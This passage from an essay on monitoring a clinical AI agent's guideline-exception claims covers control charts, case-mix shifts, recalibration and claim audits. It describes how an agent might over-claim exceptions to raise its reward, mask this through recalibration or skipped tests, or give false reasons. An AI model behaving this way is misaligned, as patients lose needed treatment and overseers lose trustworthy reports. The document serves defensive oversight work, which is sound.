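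Continually updating the expected rate from the agent's own recent claims would be worse. Steiner and colleagues criticise an earlier surgical chart for revising its standard in this way, because small, gradual changes then become part of the standard and may never cause a signal. Jones and Steiner allow updating while data are scarce, but only with observations from periods when performance was normal. For an agent, independent review of a sample of cases would have to identify those periods.

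### Control charts in clinical AI so far

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to clinical AI, mostly in simulations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a preprint largely from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a control chart for the images a model receives. A neural network reduces each image to a set of numbers, and the chart tracks how similar these are to the average for the kind of image the model was meant for.

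The simulation covered 60 days with 100 scans a day. Up to 1% of the images were of the wrong kind in the first month, rising in the second to 3% to 5% for CT scans and 2% to 4% for chest X-rays. A CUSUM chart flagged the change within two days for the CT scans and one day for the X-rays. A chart of daily averages with 3-standard-deviation limits flagged the CT scans only once, on day 37, and then went back to normal. Averaging a day's images hid the few wrong ones, much as the monthly check hid agent A's extra claims. The CUSUM chart did less well when children's X-rays were mixed in with adults', giving several false alarms before the change.

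In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) use simulated patients to test a chart for monitoring fairness. The chart tracks the gap in error rates between patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and patients with commercial insurance. They widened the gap partway through each of 48 runs, which covered 16 diseases in three populations. At the main setting, the chart detected 40 of the 48 changes, after about 3,000 patients on average, and gave 27 false alarms. A stricter limit reduced the false alarms to 11 and the detections to 38.

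All 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population may not suit another, even though their method adjusts the limit to each population's normal variation. Three populations are too few to show how common the problem is, but the result is another reason to set limits using data from the agent's own patients.

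Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, make the general case for such methods. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. They propose testing first whether the data have changed and then whether the model's accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. The second test needs correct answers for recent patients, which are often late, expensive or missing. They mention anytime-valid methods only briefly, as a way to control false alarms when many monitors run at once, and their proposal does not cover language models.

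These three papers monitor inputs, fairness and accuracy, but none charts exception claims. Unlike accuracy, a claim rate can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, although building the reference still requires them.

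## What goes wrong when the patient mix changes

A reference model describes the patients, records and medical standards of the period its data come from, and all of these can later change. A clinic might take over the patients of a nearby nursing home, or a new drug might make an old contraindication irrelevant. An agent's O/E ratio can then change even though its judgement hasn't, or stay close to 1 while its judgement gets worse.

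Agent A made 60 claims among 1,000 patients when the expected count was 33, which so far has counted against it. But suppose the share of complex patients had risen from 10% to 30%. The reference rates are 2% for simple patients and 15% for complex ones, so 700 simple and 300 complex patients should yield 14 + 45 = 59 claims. If the records show the rise, the expected count becomes 59 and the ratio of actual to expected claims is 1.02, so the agent claimed about as often as it should have. But if staff describe the extra illnesses only in free-text notes, which the agent uses and the reference model does not, the expected count stays at 33 and the ratio is 1.82, the same as if the agent had over-claimed all year.

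An unrecorded change can also hide over-claiming. Suppose the records list 300 patients as frail, and therefore complex, but 200 of them were frail for only a few months after an illness and still carry the flag after recovering. About 33 exceptions are warranted, but the expected count is 59. An agent that makes 60 claims, nearly twice as many as it should, has a ratio of 1.02. An agent that judged every patient correctly would make 33 claims, for a ratio of 0.56 and a z-score of −3.6, and reviewers would suspect it of missing exceptions.

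The standard for a warranted exception can change even if the patients and the records do not. Suppose a new anticoagulant is safe for most patients with kidney failure, so that exceptions are now warranted for 5% of complex patients instead of 15%. An agent that takes account of the new drug makes 18 + 5 = 23 claims, and its ratio against the old reference is 0.70. An agent that ignores the new drug makes 33 claims and has a ratio of 1, so it looks better until somebody updates the reference. A revised guideline can also change which decisions count, for example by recommending the drug at a lower stroke risk, which brings healthier patients into the denominator.

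Finally, the agent can change what the records show. Suppose a yearly kidney test is the only way to tell that 60 of agent A's 100 complex patients are complex, and the agent stops ordering it. The records now show 960 simple patients and 40 complex ones, so the reference expects about 25 claims. The agent doesn't know about the kidney failure either, so it makes about 25 claims although 33 are warranted. Its ratio is 1, and about eight patients get a drug they should not have. Restricting the model to characteristics that other people recorded before the agent's first contact helps only for a while, because those records go out of date and the agent decides whether anyone collects newer results.

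The table shows an agent with 1,000 patients that judges correctly from the information it has.

| Change | Exceptions warranted | Claims made | Claims expected | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 33 | 33 | 1.00 |
| More complex patients, recorded | 59 | 59 | 59 | 1.00 |
| More complex patients, unrecorded | 59 | 59 | 33 | 1.79 |
| Complex patients recover, unrecorded | 33 | 33 | 59 | 0.56 |
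| New drug makes exceptions rarer | 23 | 23 | 33 | 0.70 |
| Agent stops ordering a test | 33 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |

A CUSUM chart is no better protected. After the unrecorded rise in complex patients, agent A's upper chart with a limit of 4.5 would signal after about 380 decisions on average. That is almost as fast as if the agent's odds of making a claim had doubled, which takes about 350. (These run lengths are approximations, like the earlier ones for agent A.)

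### Why a correct risk model is not enough

A recorded change in patient mix leaves the O/E ratio at 1 but still changes how often the chart gives false alarms. Even if the agent is faultless and every expected probability is right, agent A's chart gives a false alarm about every 12,000 decisions when 10% of patients are complex, and about every 7,000 when 30% are.

Decisions about complex patients carry more evidence than decisions about simple ones. While the agent behaves as expected, each complex patient lowers the running total by 0.036 on average and each simple patient by 0.006, so one complex patient counts for about six simple ones. When the share of complex patients rises, the chart accumulates the same amount of evidence in fewer decisions. It reaches its limit sooner whether or not the agent's behavior has changed, and it detects a doubling in the odds of an exception claim after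 about 210 decisions instead of 350. The z-score for a finished year avoids this problem because its variance is recalculated from the patients the agent saw.

Wittenberg describes a study by Tian and colleagues (2015) that used the same British heart surgery data as Steiner and colleagues. It sampled patients from five mixes: the first two years' operations, the lower-risk half, the higher-risk half, and the patients of each of two surgeons. The risk model and the limit were the same throughout, but the average interval between false alarms varied considerably and was shorter for mixes with a higher average risk.

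Five mixes were too few to separate the effect of the average risk from that of the distribution's shape, so Wittenberg described the patient mix with a mathematical formula and calculated the interval between false alarms for 102,771 versions of it. The limit was set to give one false alarm per 7,500 patients with the hospital's original mix. The interval fell to about 4,300 patients with an artificial high-risk mix and rose to about 12,400 with an artificial low-risk one. The average risk mattered far more than the shape, so an operator can get a rough warning that the false-alarm rate has changed by tracking the average expected probability of a claim. Charts designed to detect smaller changes were more sensitive to the mix.

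Those were extreme cases. Among the hospital's surgeons, the interval for the lower chart ranged from about 5,900 to 11,500 patients, depending on their patient mix. Year-to-year shifts in the hospital's overall mix changed the interval by only about a tenth. At a hospital this stable, copying a limit from one surgeon to another would do more harm than keeping the same limit for a few years. The same may be true of copying limits between clinics that use the same agent.

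Wittenberg's calculations also show that Steiner and colleagues' interval of 9,600 patients looked too long mainly because of coarse rounding in the original work, not because of a different patient mix. A finer calculation with patients from the original two years gives about 7,400.

The effect of a badly fitted risk model also depends on the patient mix. In *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error* (2019), it ranged from almost nothing to a doubling of the false alarm rate.

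Wittenberg simulated three series of operations, each with a change at patient 201. When the odds of death doubled and the mix stayed the same, the chart correctly signalled at patient 342. When the patients became riskier but the surgery was as good as before, the chart gave a false alarm at patient 349. When the odds doubled but the patients became less risky, it did not signal at all. These are single runs, and the false alarm was unlucky. With an average of 4,300 patients between false alarms, only about 3% of such runs would have one within 150 patients. The missed change is more typical, because charts detect changes slowly when patients are low-risk. Even with limits recalculated for each mix, detecting doubled odds took an average of 296 patients in the lowest-risk mix and 142 in the highest-risk one. Detecting halved odds took an average of 601 and 224 patients, respectively.

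### Limits that follow the patients

If the right limit depends on the patients, one solution is to recalculate it as each patient arrives. Zhang and Woodall (2015), in *Dynamic probability control limits for risk-adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM charts*, proposed doing this by simulation. Their limits keep the chance of a false alarm constant at every patient, given that none has occurred before.

For agent A, a program could simulate 120,000 faultless agents that see the same patients in the same order as the real one. At each patient, every simulated agent makes a claim at random with that patient's expected probability, and the program updates its score. To get one false alarm per 12,000 decisions, the program sets the limit for that patient at a level that about 10 of the 120,000 scores exceed. It drops those 10 and repeats the procedure with the others at the next patient. (The match is rough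 for the first few patients, because the scores can take only a few values.)

If the share of complex patients increases from 10% to 30%, the limit rises from about 4.5 to about 5. False alarms stay at one per 12,000 decisions, and the chart still detects doubled odds after about 240 decisions, sooner than with the old mix. Nobody has to predict the mix or notice that it has changed. Zhang's 2015 dissertation, *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, which covers the joint work, reports simulations in which the method needed no assumptions about the distribution of patients' risks. *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Lower and Two-Sided Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM Charts* (2017) extends the method to charts that would detect under-claiming.

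Hubig and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, simulating one limit for each hospital from its number of cases and its case mix. This takes much less computing, but if the mix changes, the limit is inaccurate until someone recalculates it.

However, dynamic limits depend on the expected probabilities. If the records list 200 new complex patients as simple, the simulated agents treat them as simple too. The limit stays near 4.5, and the chart signals after about 380 decisions, as before. The same applies when a new drug changes the standard. Zhang found that errors in estimating the risk model still affect a chart with dynamic limits, though less than one with a fixed limit. The effect depended most on the size of the original sample, the overall event rate and the chosen interval between false alarms.

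The expected probabilities can become inaccurate, so an operator may want to monitor them directly. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) generalises the surgical chart to test whether any model's predicted probabilities still match the outcomes. The chart uses dynamic limits and needs only the predictions and outcomes. It describes a departure from calibration with two numbers, δ and γ, which change the odds of an event from *o* to δ*o*^γ. Setting δ to 2 and γ to 1 gives the familiar test for doubled odds.

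A γ below 1 brings high and low probabilities closer together, as happens when staff stop recording accurately which patients are complex. If claim rates of 2% for simple patients and 15% for complex ones became 5% and 10%, δ would be about 0.2 and γ about 0.35. A test for doubled odds is badly suited to this pattern because the rate rises in one group and falls in the other. An agent that over-claimed for simple patients and under-claimed for complex ones would produce the same pattern, so the chart can't show whether the agent or the records have changed. Franck and colleagues demonstrate their method with simulations and a program that distinguishes pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals, which are very different settings from a clinic.

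### When the agent affects its own evidence

Better limits do not help if the agent has influenced which patients and results appear in the data. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, illustrate this with a program that predicts which patients will go into septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, if they get only standard care. Doctors who see a high predicted risk may give antibiotics sooner. This prevents some cases of shock, so the predictions that prompted the treatment look wrong.

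If an agent claims an exception and withholds an anticoagulant because of a past bleed, and the patient does well, nobody learns whether the drug would have caused another bleed. An operator who used such outcomes to decide when exceptions are warranted would see only the results of the choices the agent made.

The outcomes of untreated patients still show what happens under standard care, but their average is misleading because most of these patients have a low predicted risk. Feng and colleagues show that a monitor can still use these outcomes if it compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. The stricter condition is that, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This fails if doctors treat someone because they look ill in a way the record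 does not capture.

The other condition allows such hidden judgement as long as its effect stays constant. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% have an actual risk of 20%, but doctors treat those who look worst, leaving an untreated group with a risk of 15%. If the risk rises to 30% for all these patients and to 25% for the untreated ones, the monitor still measures the full rise of 10 points. It would measure a smaller rise if doctors began to distrust the program and relied more on their own impressions just as its predictions got worse. In a simulation of that worst case, the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%.

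Too much trust in the program can also delay the alarm. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated almost everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost no one below it. When the program's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because few of those patients were left untreated. When errors grew equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference. An agent that makes the treatment decision itself resembles the case of complete trust. If it always prescribes a drug for a certain kind of patient, the data contain no untreated patients of that kind.

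Another test of the method used records of 2,434 surgical patients and a program that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The chart began in December 2019 and signalled a change in late 2020, though its shape suggested the change had started in May. The hospital had altered how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The chart could not distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers recommend having a team ready to investigate.

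*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem more broadly, under the name *performativity*. It lists several ways a program that predicts hospital readmissions could affect its own data. For example, doctors might consult it only for difficult cases, or its reputation might lead patients to join or leave the hospital. Similarly, an agent known for excusing patients from an unpopular treatment could attract people who want to avoid that treatment.

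Referrals can have a large effect on an agent's count. Suppose agent A refers 40 of its 100 complex patients to a specialist, and exceptions are warranted for 12 of them. That leaves 21 warranted exceptions, three among the remaining 60 complex patients and 18 among the simple ones. The reference still applies its 15% rate to the remaining complex patients, so the expected count is 27. The agent could add six unwarranted claims to the 21 warranted ones and have an O/E of 1.

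Feng and colleagues compare six monitoring designs, each pairing one of three criteria with one of two data sources. The simplest criterion requires the program's positive and negative predictions to be right often enough on average. For exceptions, this would mean checking what share of claims were warranted and what share of decisions to comply were correct. The second criterion sets the same requirement for each chosen group of patients. The third requires that predicted risks not be more extreme than actual risks in any group, beyond a small tolerance.

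The data can come from ordinary practice or from patients whose treatment is decided partly at random. Designs that use the first two criteria weight results to correct for unequal chances of treatment, so if a patient had only a 10% chance of the treatment she received, her result counts ten times. With random assignment these chances are known, but in ordinary practice researchers have to estimate them in a separate study before monitoring begins. The weights also become unstable when doctors nearly always follow the program. The third criterion doesn't need weights, but its statistic is harder to interpret, and it can signal simply because the model was inaccurate from the start.

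In simulations of 12 kinds of change, the third criterion was consistently the best at detecting problems among the methods that corrected for treatment. A method without any correction was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. Random assignment helped only when the change affected the treatment that doctors rarely chose. The researchers conclude that using the third criterion with ordinary data is reasonable for their readmission program, if doctors' decisions depend only on factors the monitor can account for.

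Assigning anticoagulants at random to patients with recent brain bleeds would be wrong, but an operator could send a random 5% of eligible patients to clinicians who decide without the agent. At agent A's clinic, those 50 patients a year would include only one or two warranted exceptions. Fifty similar clinics would supply 2,500 patients and about 82 warranted exceptions a year, enough to estimate the overall rate with a standard error of about 11% of that rate. The agent's current choices would not affect these patients' treatment or tests, but the clinicians might still miss exceptions, and their time would cost money.

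### What the defences cost

Monitoring the patient mix itself is the easiest defence, because it requires no judgement about exceptions. The operator tracks the share of complex patients, their average expected probability and perhaps a few other characteristics. Agent A sees about 83 patients a month, so a rise in complex patients from about 8 a month to 25 would be obvious at once. Wittenberg recommends that anyone who does not use dynamic limits monitor the patient mix alongside performance.

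Input monitoring can reveal an unrecorded change only through other data. For example, if patients' average age and number of prescriptions rise while the share coded as complex stays the same, somebody should check the coding. Input monitoring gives no warning of a new standard, and it produces its own false alerts. Testing 20 characteristics every month at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alert a month when nothing had changed.

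To extend the earlier comparison of two versions, the operator runs the agent on a fixed set of stored reference cases every month as well as after every update. If agent A's live ratio rises to 1.82 but it claims exceptions for the same stored cases as before, the patients or their records have probably changed. If it also claims many more exceptions on the stored cases, the agent has changed.

The panel's review to decide which exceptions are warranted takes the most time, up to 125 hours for 50 warranted exceptions. Clinicians must revisit the affected cases whenever a guideline changes, and the stored cases gradually become less like the clinic's current patients. If a developer uses the cases in training, good results on them may no longer be strong evidence of how the agent makes live decisions. Stored cases also already include test results, so testing on them would not reveal that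 the agent has stopped ordering kidney tests.

Having independent clinicians review a sample of recent decisions can reveal both unrecorded changes and changes in the standard. In the example where 200 complex patients are recorded as simple, the rate of warranted exceptions among patients recorded as simple rises from 2% to 4.9%. A random sample of 300 patients from this group would contain about 15 warranted exceptions instead of 6, a difference of more than 3 standard deviations. Reviewing it would take about 25 hours.

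A steady reviewer error matters less here than when reviewers first set the reference. If they wrongly accept about the same number of exceptions in every sample, most of that error cancels when the operator compares one sample with the next. Feng and colleagues' condition of constant bias rests on the same reasoning. For the error to cancel, the reviewers and their instructions must be similar each time, and the reviewers must not know what the agent decided. They may also need to contact some patients or repeat tests, because a kidney result that nobody collected won't be in the chart.

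These defences work best together. Once set up, input monitoring and reference cases can run every month with little extra work, and their results can help decide which cases clinicians should review. But some of the cases clinicians adjudicate should always be chosen at random. Otherwise, a change that affects neither the recorded inputs nor the stored cases could go unnoticed indefinitely.

### How recalibration can hide over-claiming

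Scheduled recalibration means refitting the reference at fixed intervals so that the expected rate reflects new drugs and recording habits. Its effect depends on which data the operator uses for the refit, and the agent's own claims are a bad choice even if the operator refits only once a quarter.

Suppose an agent sees 1,000 patients a quarter with agent A's original mix and starts by making 33 claims, the correct number. Its claims then grow by 10% every quarter, while the operator automatically resets the expected count to the previous quarter's claims. After eight quarters the agent makes 71 claims, more than twice as many as are warranted. The expected count is now 64, so the ratio is 1.10, as it has been every quarter, and the excess has never reached one standard deviation. Against the original expected count of 33, the agent would have been more than 3 standard deviations too high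 by the fifth quarter, and its ratio would now be 2.14.

If claims grow by a fraction *g* each quarter and the reference is *L* quarters old, the ratio of observed to expected claims settles at (1 + *g*)^*L*, however long the growth continues. Recalibrating less often makes slow growth easier to see, but leaves the reference out of date for longer after a real change. A reference based on claims from other agents that run the same model is no safer.

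Retraining can help when the data record something independent of the program. In the surgical example, Feng and colleagues retrained the nausea model after every 10 patients, and it stayed accurate enough that the chart gave no alarm. In their simulations, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients after a large change. After a smaller change, retraining often corrected the model before there was enough evidence for an alarm, and fewer than half of the runs gave one.

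In that case, the absence of an alarm was mostly good news, because retraining had fitted the model to how often patients actually vomited. An exception claim, however, is the agent's own decision, so refitting the reference to claims only makes it better at predicting what the agent will do. This removes the alarm without making any claim more appropriate.

Feng and colleagues say that updating and monitoring need separate data even when outcomes are independent, because reusing the same results can bias the test. They used 40% of the surgical patients for retraining and 60% for monitoring. This left fewer patients for the chart, so collecting the 200 it needed to start took from July 2019 to October 2020.

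An operator can recalibrate more safely by taking the new level from a fresh adjudicated sample and keeping the original reference for comparison. The operator should apply both references to the current patients, so that a recorded change in the mix affects them equally. The ratio of observed to expected claims under the original reference then equals the ratio under the current one multiplied by the factor by which recalibration changed the expected count. For the agent whose claims grew by 10% a quarter, the original ratio is 2.14, the current ratio is 1.10, and the factor is 1.95. Recalibration has therefore nearly doubled the number of exceptions regarded as normal for the same patients. A new drug or a revised guideline might justify that, but the operator should accept it only if clinicians who reviewed recent cases also found nearly twice as many warranted exceptions.

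## Finding out whether an unusual rate means misuse

When a funnel plot or a CUSUM chart gives a signal, the agent's exception claims differ from what the reference predicts. The claims could all be warranted, because a faulty log or sicker patients can produce the same signal. Researchers who studied British family doctors had the same problem. They never settled how much misuse there was, even though they had figures for almost every practice in England and knew exactly how doctors could profit from exceptions.

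### The search for misuse in general practice

Tim Doran and others analysed the first year of the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The median English practice excepted 6% of patients, but 1% of practices excepted more than 15%. The exception rate was the strongest predictor of reported achievement, which rose by 0.31% for each extra 1% of patients excepted. Some of this rise is automatic, because excepted patients are left out of the calculation. If a practice treats 80 of its 100 patients and excepts one of the others, its achievement rises from 80% to 80.8%. The observed rise was smaller than that, so practices with more exceptions probably treated a smaller share of their patients. This could be because their doctors misused exceptions or because honest doctors had sicker patients.

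*Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2012) used unpublished data on the reasons for exceptions in 8,229 practices in 2008-09. On the 37 indicators with usable reasons, the median exception rate was 2.7%. Logistical reasons, such as recent registration, accounted for 40.6% of exceptions, and patients' refusals ("informed dissent") for 30.1%. The median rate of informed dissent was 0.44%, but 1% of practices recorded it for more than 5.7% of patients, about 13 times the median.

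Exceptions raised the cost of the scheme by £30.8 million that year, or £3,834 for the average practice. Doran and colleagues got this figure by estimating what each practice would have earned if it had excepted nobody. It therefore includes payments from warranted exceptions, so misuse could have cost at most this much. Two of the 62 clinical indicators accounted for more than a quarter of the money. One of them required doctors to assess the severity of depression. Many doctors found this unworkable, and an advisory committee later recommended dropping the indicator. Similarly, if many AI agents claim exceptions to the same guideline, the guideline may be at fault.

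Exception rates were higher for indicators worth more points. They were also higher in practices that had missed the full payment for the same indicator a year earlier, by 2.3% on average (probably percentage points, given the kind of model). Once the researchers allowed for payment thresholds, points and other factors, indicators measuring outcomes no longer had significantly more exceptions than those measuring processes. The large raw difference described earlier may therefore come from how the scheme paid for the two types of indicator. But the scheme's designers had set lower thresholds where they expected a target to be harder to reach, so the effects of payment and difficulty are hard to separate.

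#### Comparing practices that could and could not profit

A high exception rate alone is weak evidence of gaming. In *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008) looked for a difference in exception rates that the payment rules would create. Suppose two practices each have 100 eligible patients, and payment for an indicator stops rising at 70%. The first practice treats 63 patients, so it earns more with each untreated patient it excepts until it reaches the threshold. The second treats 80 and earns nothing by excepting anyone. If the practices have similar patients, they should except at the same rate when exceptions depend only on patients' needs, but the first should except more if money also influences the decision.

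The researchers sorted 916 Scottish practices on each of 65 indicators by their results in 2004-05, then compared their exception rates in 2005-06. They used the earlier year's results because exceptions can themselves lift a practice over the threshold in the year they are claimed. By 2005-06 the practices knew how they had done the year before, and the value of a point had risen from £70 to £124.60. The comparison adjusted for local illness, deprivation, ethnicity and other characteristics.

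Practices that had been below the threshold had higher exception rates the next year on 60 of the 65 indicators, and on more than half of the 65 the difference was statistically significant. For the ACE inhibitor indicator described earlier, practices already above the threshold had an exception rate about 38% lower than the others. The indicator with the most exceptions was beta blockers for heart disease, at 27.6%, and it showed no sign of gaming. Its threshold was only 50%, and 96% of practices had already passed it, so hardly anyone stood to gain. (With so few practices below the threshold, the test could also have missed a real effect.)

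The paper gives two estimates of how many exceptions were unwarranted. According to its abstract, practices that had been below the threshold may have wrongly excepted 0.87% of patients, or 10.9% of all those they excepted. Its introduction compares these practices' actual exception rate of 8.55% with an estimated rate of 7.25% without the incentive, which would make about 15% of their exceptions unwarranted. Practices were below the threshold in about a quarter of cases, so the share across all practices would be nearer 3% or 4%.

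Both estimates assume that practices above the threshold recorded their exceptions correctly. But a practice that gains nothing from an exception has no financial reason to record even a warranted one, and Doran and colleagues list this among the reasons why their figures may be too low. If 8% of patients at every practice warranted an exception, and practices above the threshold left a tenth of those exceptions unrecorded, the gap would be 0.8 percentage points, close to the lower estimate, without any misuse. The Scottish comparison is good evidence that money affected how many exceptions doctors recorded, but weaker evidence that the extra ones were unwarranted.

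Money may also have affected which patients a practice counted as having a disease. Under the payment formula, a practice above the threshold gained by reporting more patients with a disease, and one below it gained by reporting fewer. Practices that had been above the threshold reported 3.5% more patients than they otherwise would have. But practices above the threshold could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income, so most doctors were not just maximising their pay.

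#### Interviews and patient records

Campbell, Hannon and Lester interviewed 66 staff at 27 practices, including 24 doctors and 20 practice managers, for *Exception reporting in the quality and outcomes framework*. One manager called exception reporting "very much [a] last resort" for patients who did not respond to the practice's efforts. People have a reason to describe their own conduct favourably, so the interviews are weak evidence of how often misuse happened. They are more useful for understanding how exceptions were recorded. Non-clinical staff often entered the codes for patients who had refused or had not responded, so a wrong code need not reflect a doctor's judgement.

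*Associations between exemption and survival outcomes* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2015) is the study that comes closest to checking individual exceptions. It used the records of 2.46 million patients in 644 practices from 2006-07 to 2011-12. After adjustment for age, smoking, deprivation and 16 conditions, patients whom doctors had excepted on clinical grounds had a 37% higher risk of dying in the following year than patients without an exception, and patients who had declined care had a 20% higher risk. Missing the care may have harmed these patients, or they may have been sicker in ways the adjustment did not capture, and the study cannot separate these explanations. The odds of an exception on clinical grounds were 69 times as high for patients with four or more conditions as for those with one. This is roughly what we would expect if doctors used exceptions for complicated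 patients, though patients with more conditions also fall under more indicators.

Among diabetic patients with an exception, 48% met the standard anyway. The share ranged from 8% for treating early signs of kidney damage to 80% for measuring blood pressure. Kontopantelis and colleagues suggest that a high share could mean doctors were excepting patients too readily, or that patients who had refused later changed their minds. The national figures leave out exceptions for patients who met the standard, which is another reason for an agent's operator to log every claim.

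#### How common was gaming?

The studies agree that most practices excepted few patients and a small minority excepted many. Two studies also tested whether practices that had missed full payment excepted more patients the next year, and both found that they did. Gravelle and colleagues take this as evidence of gaming. Doran and colleagues think it raises the possibility, but they cite little evidence of widespread fraud and note that larger practices, for example, may be better organised and so better at finding patients who qualify. They also acknowledge that local monitoring varied and could have missed low-level misuse. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* describes outside inspections as incomplete and of unknown effectiveness.

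None of these researchers read charts to see which exceptions were warranted. Stephen Persell's reviewers did so in the American study described earlier, but the doctors it examined had no money at stake. Most likely, payment modestly raised exception rates in practices that stood to gain, and an unknown part of the increase was unwarranted.

### Testing whether the reward affects an agent's claims

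An operator can use the Scottish design if claiming an exception raises an agent's expected reward for some patients but not for others. Under the toy reward in the first section, claiming an exception raises the expected reward whenever the chance of meeting the blood pressure target is below 50%.

Patients with a 45% chance and a 55% chance are clinically similar. Suppose the agent claims exceptions for 7% of patients with a chance of 50% to 60%, and for 20% of those with a chance of 40% to 50%. If the rate changes only gradually on either side of 50%, the jump at 50% probably comes from the reward. A gradual rise across the whole range as the chance falls would be less suspicious, since patients who are harder to treat may well have more warranted exceptions.

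The operator needs to get its estimate of each patient's chance from a source other than the agent, and errors in that estimate will blur the jump. But this test can avoid the main weakness of the Scottish one, because clinicians can review cases on both sides of the line to find out whether the agent claims too many exceptions below it or too few above it.

### What to check after a signal

An operator should first verify the data, as the British scheme required, and then check the case mix, local services, the agent's version and finally the agent's judgement. The early checks take little effort, and mistakes in the data would distort every later check. Suppose agent A has triggered a signal by claiming 60 exceptions when 33 were expected.

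The operator should first check whether the 60 claims are real. The log may contain the same claim twice, or a new form may fill in the exception field by default. The operator should also find out who or what entered each code. Suppose the software sent four claims twice, so the correct count is 56.

Next, someone who did not use the agent's notes should compare a sample of charts with the patient characteristics in the reference model. If 30 of the 900 patients recorded as simple turn out to be complex, the expected count rises from 33 to about 37.

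Exceptions can also result from problems with local services rather than the agent's judgement. Doran and colleagues found unusually many exceptions for confirming a stroke diagnosis with further tests. Most were for logistical reasons, which suggested problems with access to specialists. Suppose agent A makes five of its claims because patients cannot get the blood tests they need before starting an anticoagulant, and the clinic confirms this. The patients still need the tests, but changing the agent would not help them. If the reference covers only clinical reasons, these claims should be excluded from the comparison.

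| After checking | Claims | Expected | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60 | 33 | 4.9 |
| Data and coding | 56 | 33 | 4.2 |
| Case mix | 56 | 37 | 3.3 |
| Local services | 51 | 37 | 2.4 |

Agent A still has 14 more claims than expected. An investigator who looks only for innocent explanations will usually find some, as the Mid Staffordshire trust did in its coding. The operator should decide on the checks in advance and look for errors in both directions, including those that make the excess look smaller, such as claims missing from the log or patients wrongly recorded as complex. Running the same checks on a few agents with ordinary rates also helps. If their logs contain just as many duplicates, duplicates do not explain agent A's higher rate.

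The fourth check is whether the excess began with a new version. If every clinic's rate rose on the day of an update, rerunning the stored cases can confirm that the update is the cause. A version includes both the model and the agent's written instructions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write up consultations. A second AI checked the notes for errors, and changing only its instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Even a small edit to an agent's instructions could likewise change its exception rate.

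Finding the update that changed the rate does not show whether the change was bad, because the old version may have been missing warranted exceptions that the new one claims. Only clinicians who review the cases can decide this, which is why the agent's judgement comes last.

This order is for finding the cause, but patients may need protection before it is found. If wrong claims could deprive them of an urgent treatment, clinicians should take over those decisions while the inquiry continues. The operator should first make sure enough clinicians are available. Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly argue that switching off an AI system that blocks unsafe advice may remove a safeguard, and that somebody therefore has to check the fallback first.

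### Auditing a sample of claims

To estimate how many claims are unwarranted, clinicians should review a random sample. Reviewing only the most suspicious claims would uncover more unwarranted ones, but it would not show how common they are.

The reviewers should first judge each case without knowing what the agent decided. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The operator can mix the sampled claims with similar cases in which the agent claimed no exception, remove the agent's notes, and ask the reviewers whether the guideline should apply to each patient. The reviewers can then read the agent's stated reason and check it against the rest of the chart. This second step can reveal cases in which an exception was warranted but the agent gave a false reason for it, such as a bleed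 that never happened.

At least two clinicians should judge each case separately. If they disagree because one overlooked a brain bleed in the chart, a third can settle it. If they disagree as a matter of judgment, the operator should keep both answers, as when setting the reference. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three urologists read transcripts of 124 consultations and used the same guidelines to decide which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair.

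Suppose 100 clinics like agent A's use the same version, which has made 6,000 claims when 3,300 were expected. Reviewers read 30 of the claims and find 9 unwarranted, or 30%. The 95% interval runs from about 17% to 48%, so between 1,000 and 2,900 claims may be unwarranted. That is enough to show a problem, since Persell's reviewers rejected only 3.1%, but the size of the problem is still very uncertain.

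| Claims reviewed | Unwarranted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 17% to 48% |
| 120 | 36 | 23% to 39% |
| 300 | 90 | 25% to 35% |

The audit can also test the reference. If the expected count of 3,300 is right and the agent claims every warranted exception, 2,700 of its 6,000 claims are unwarranted, or 45%. The sample of 30 is consistent with that. But if reviewers read 120 claims and reject 36, the interval for the unwarranted share has an upper limit of 39%. At least 3,660 claims are then probably warranted, and the reference is too low. The agent still over-claims, but by less than its O/E ratio of 1.82 suggests.

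Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 10% of warranted claims, an agent whose claims are all warranted will appear to have made 10% of them without good reason. The operator can estimate this error by including claims from clinicians or from agents with ordinary rates, without telling the reviewers who made each claim. If reviewers reject 30% of the suspect agent's claims and 12% of the others, the difference of 18 percentage points is a better guide to misuse than the 30% alone.

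### Auditing decisions without a claim

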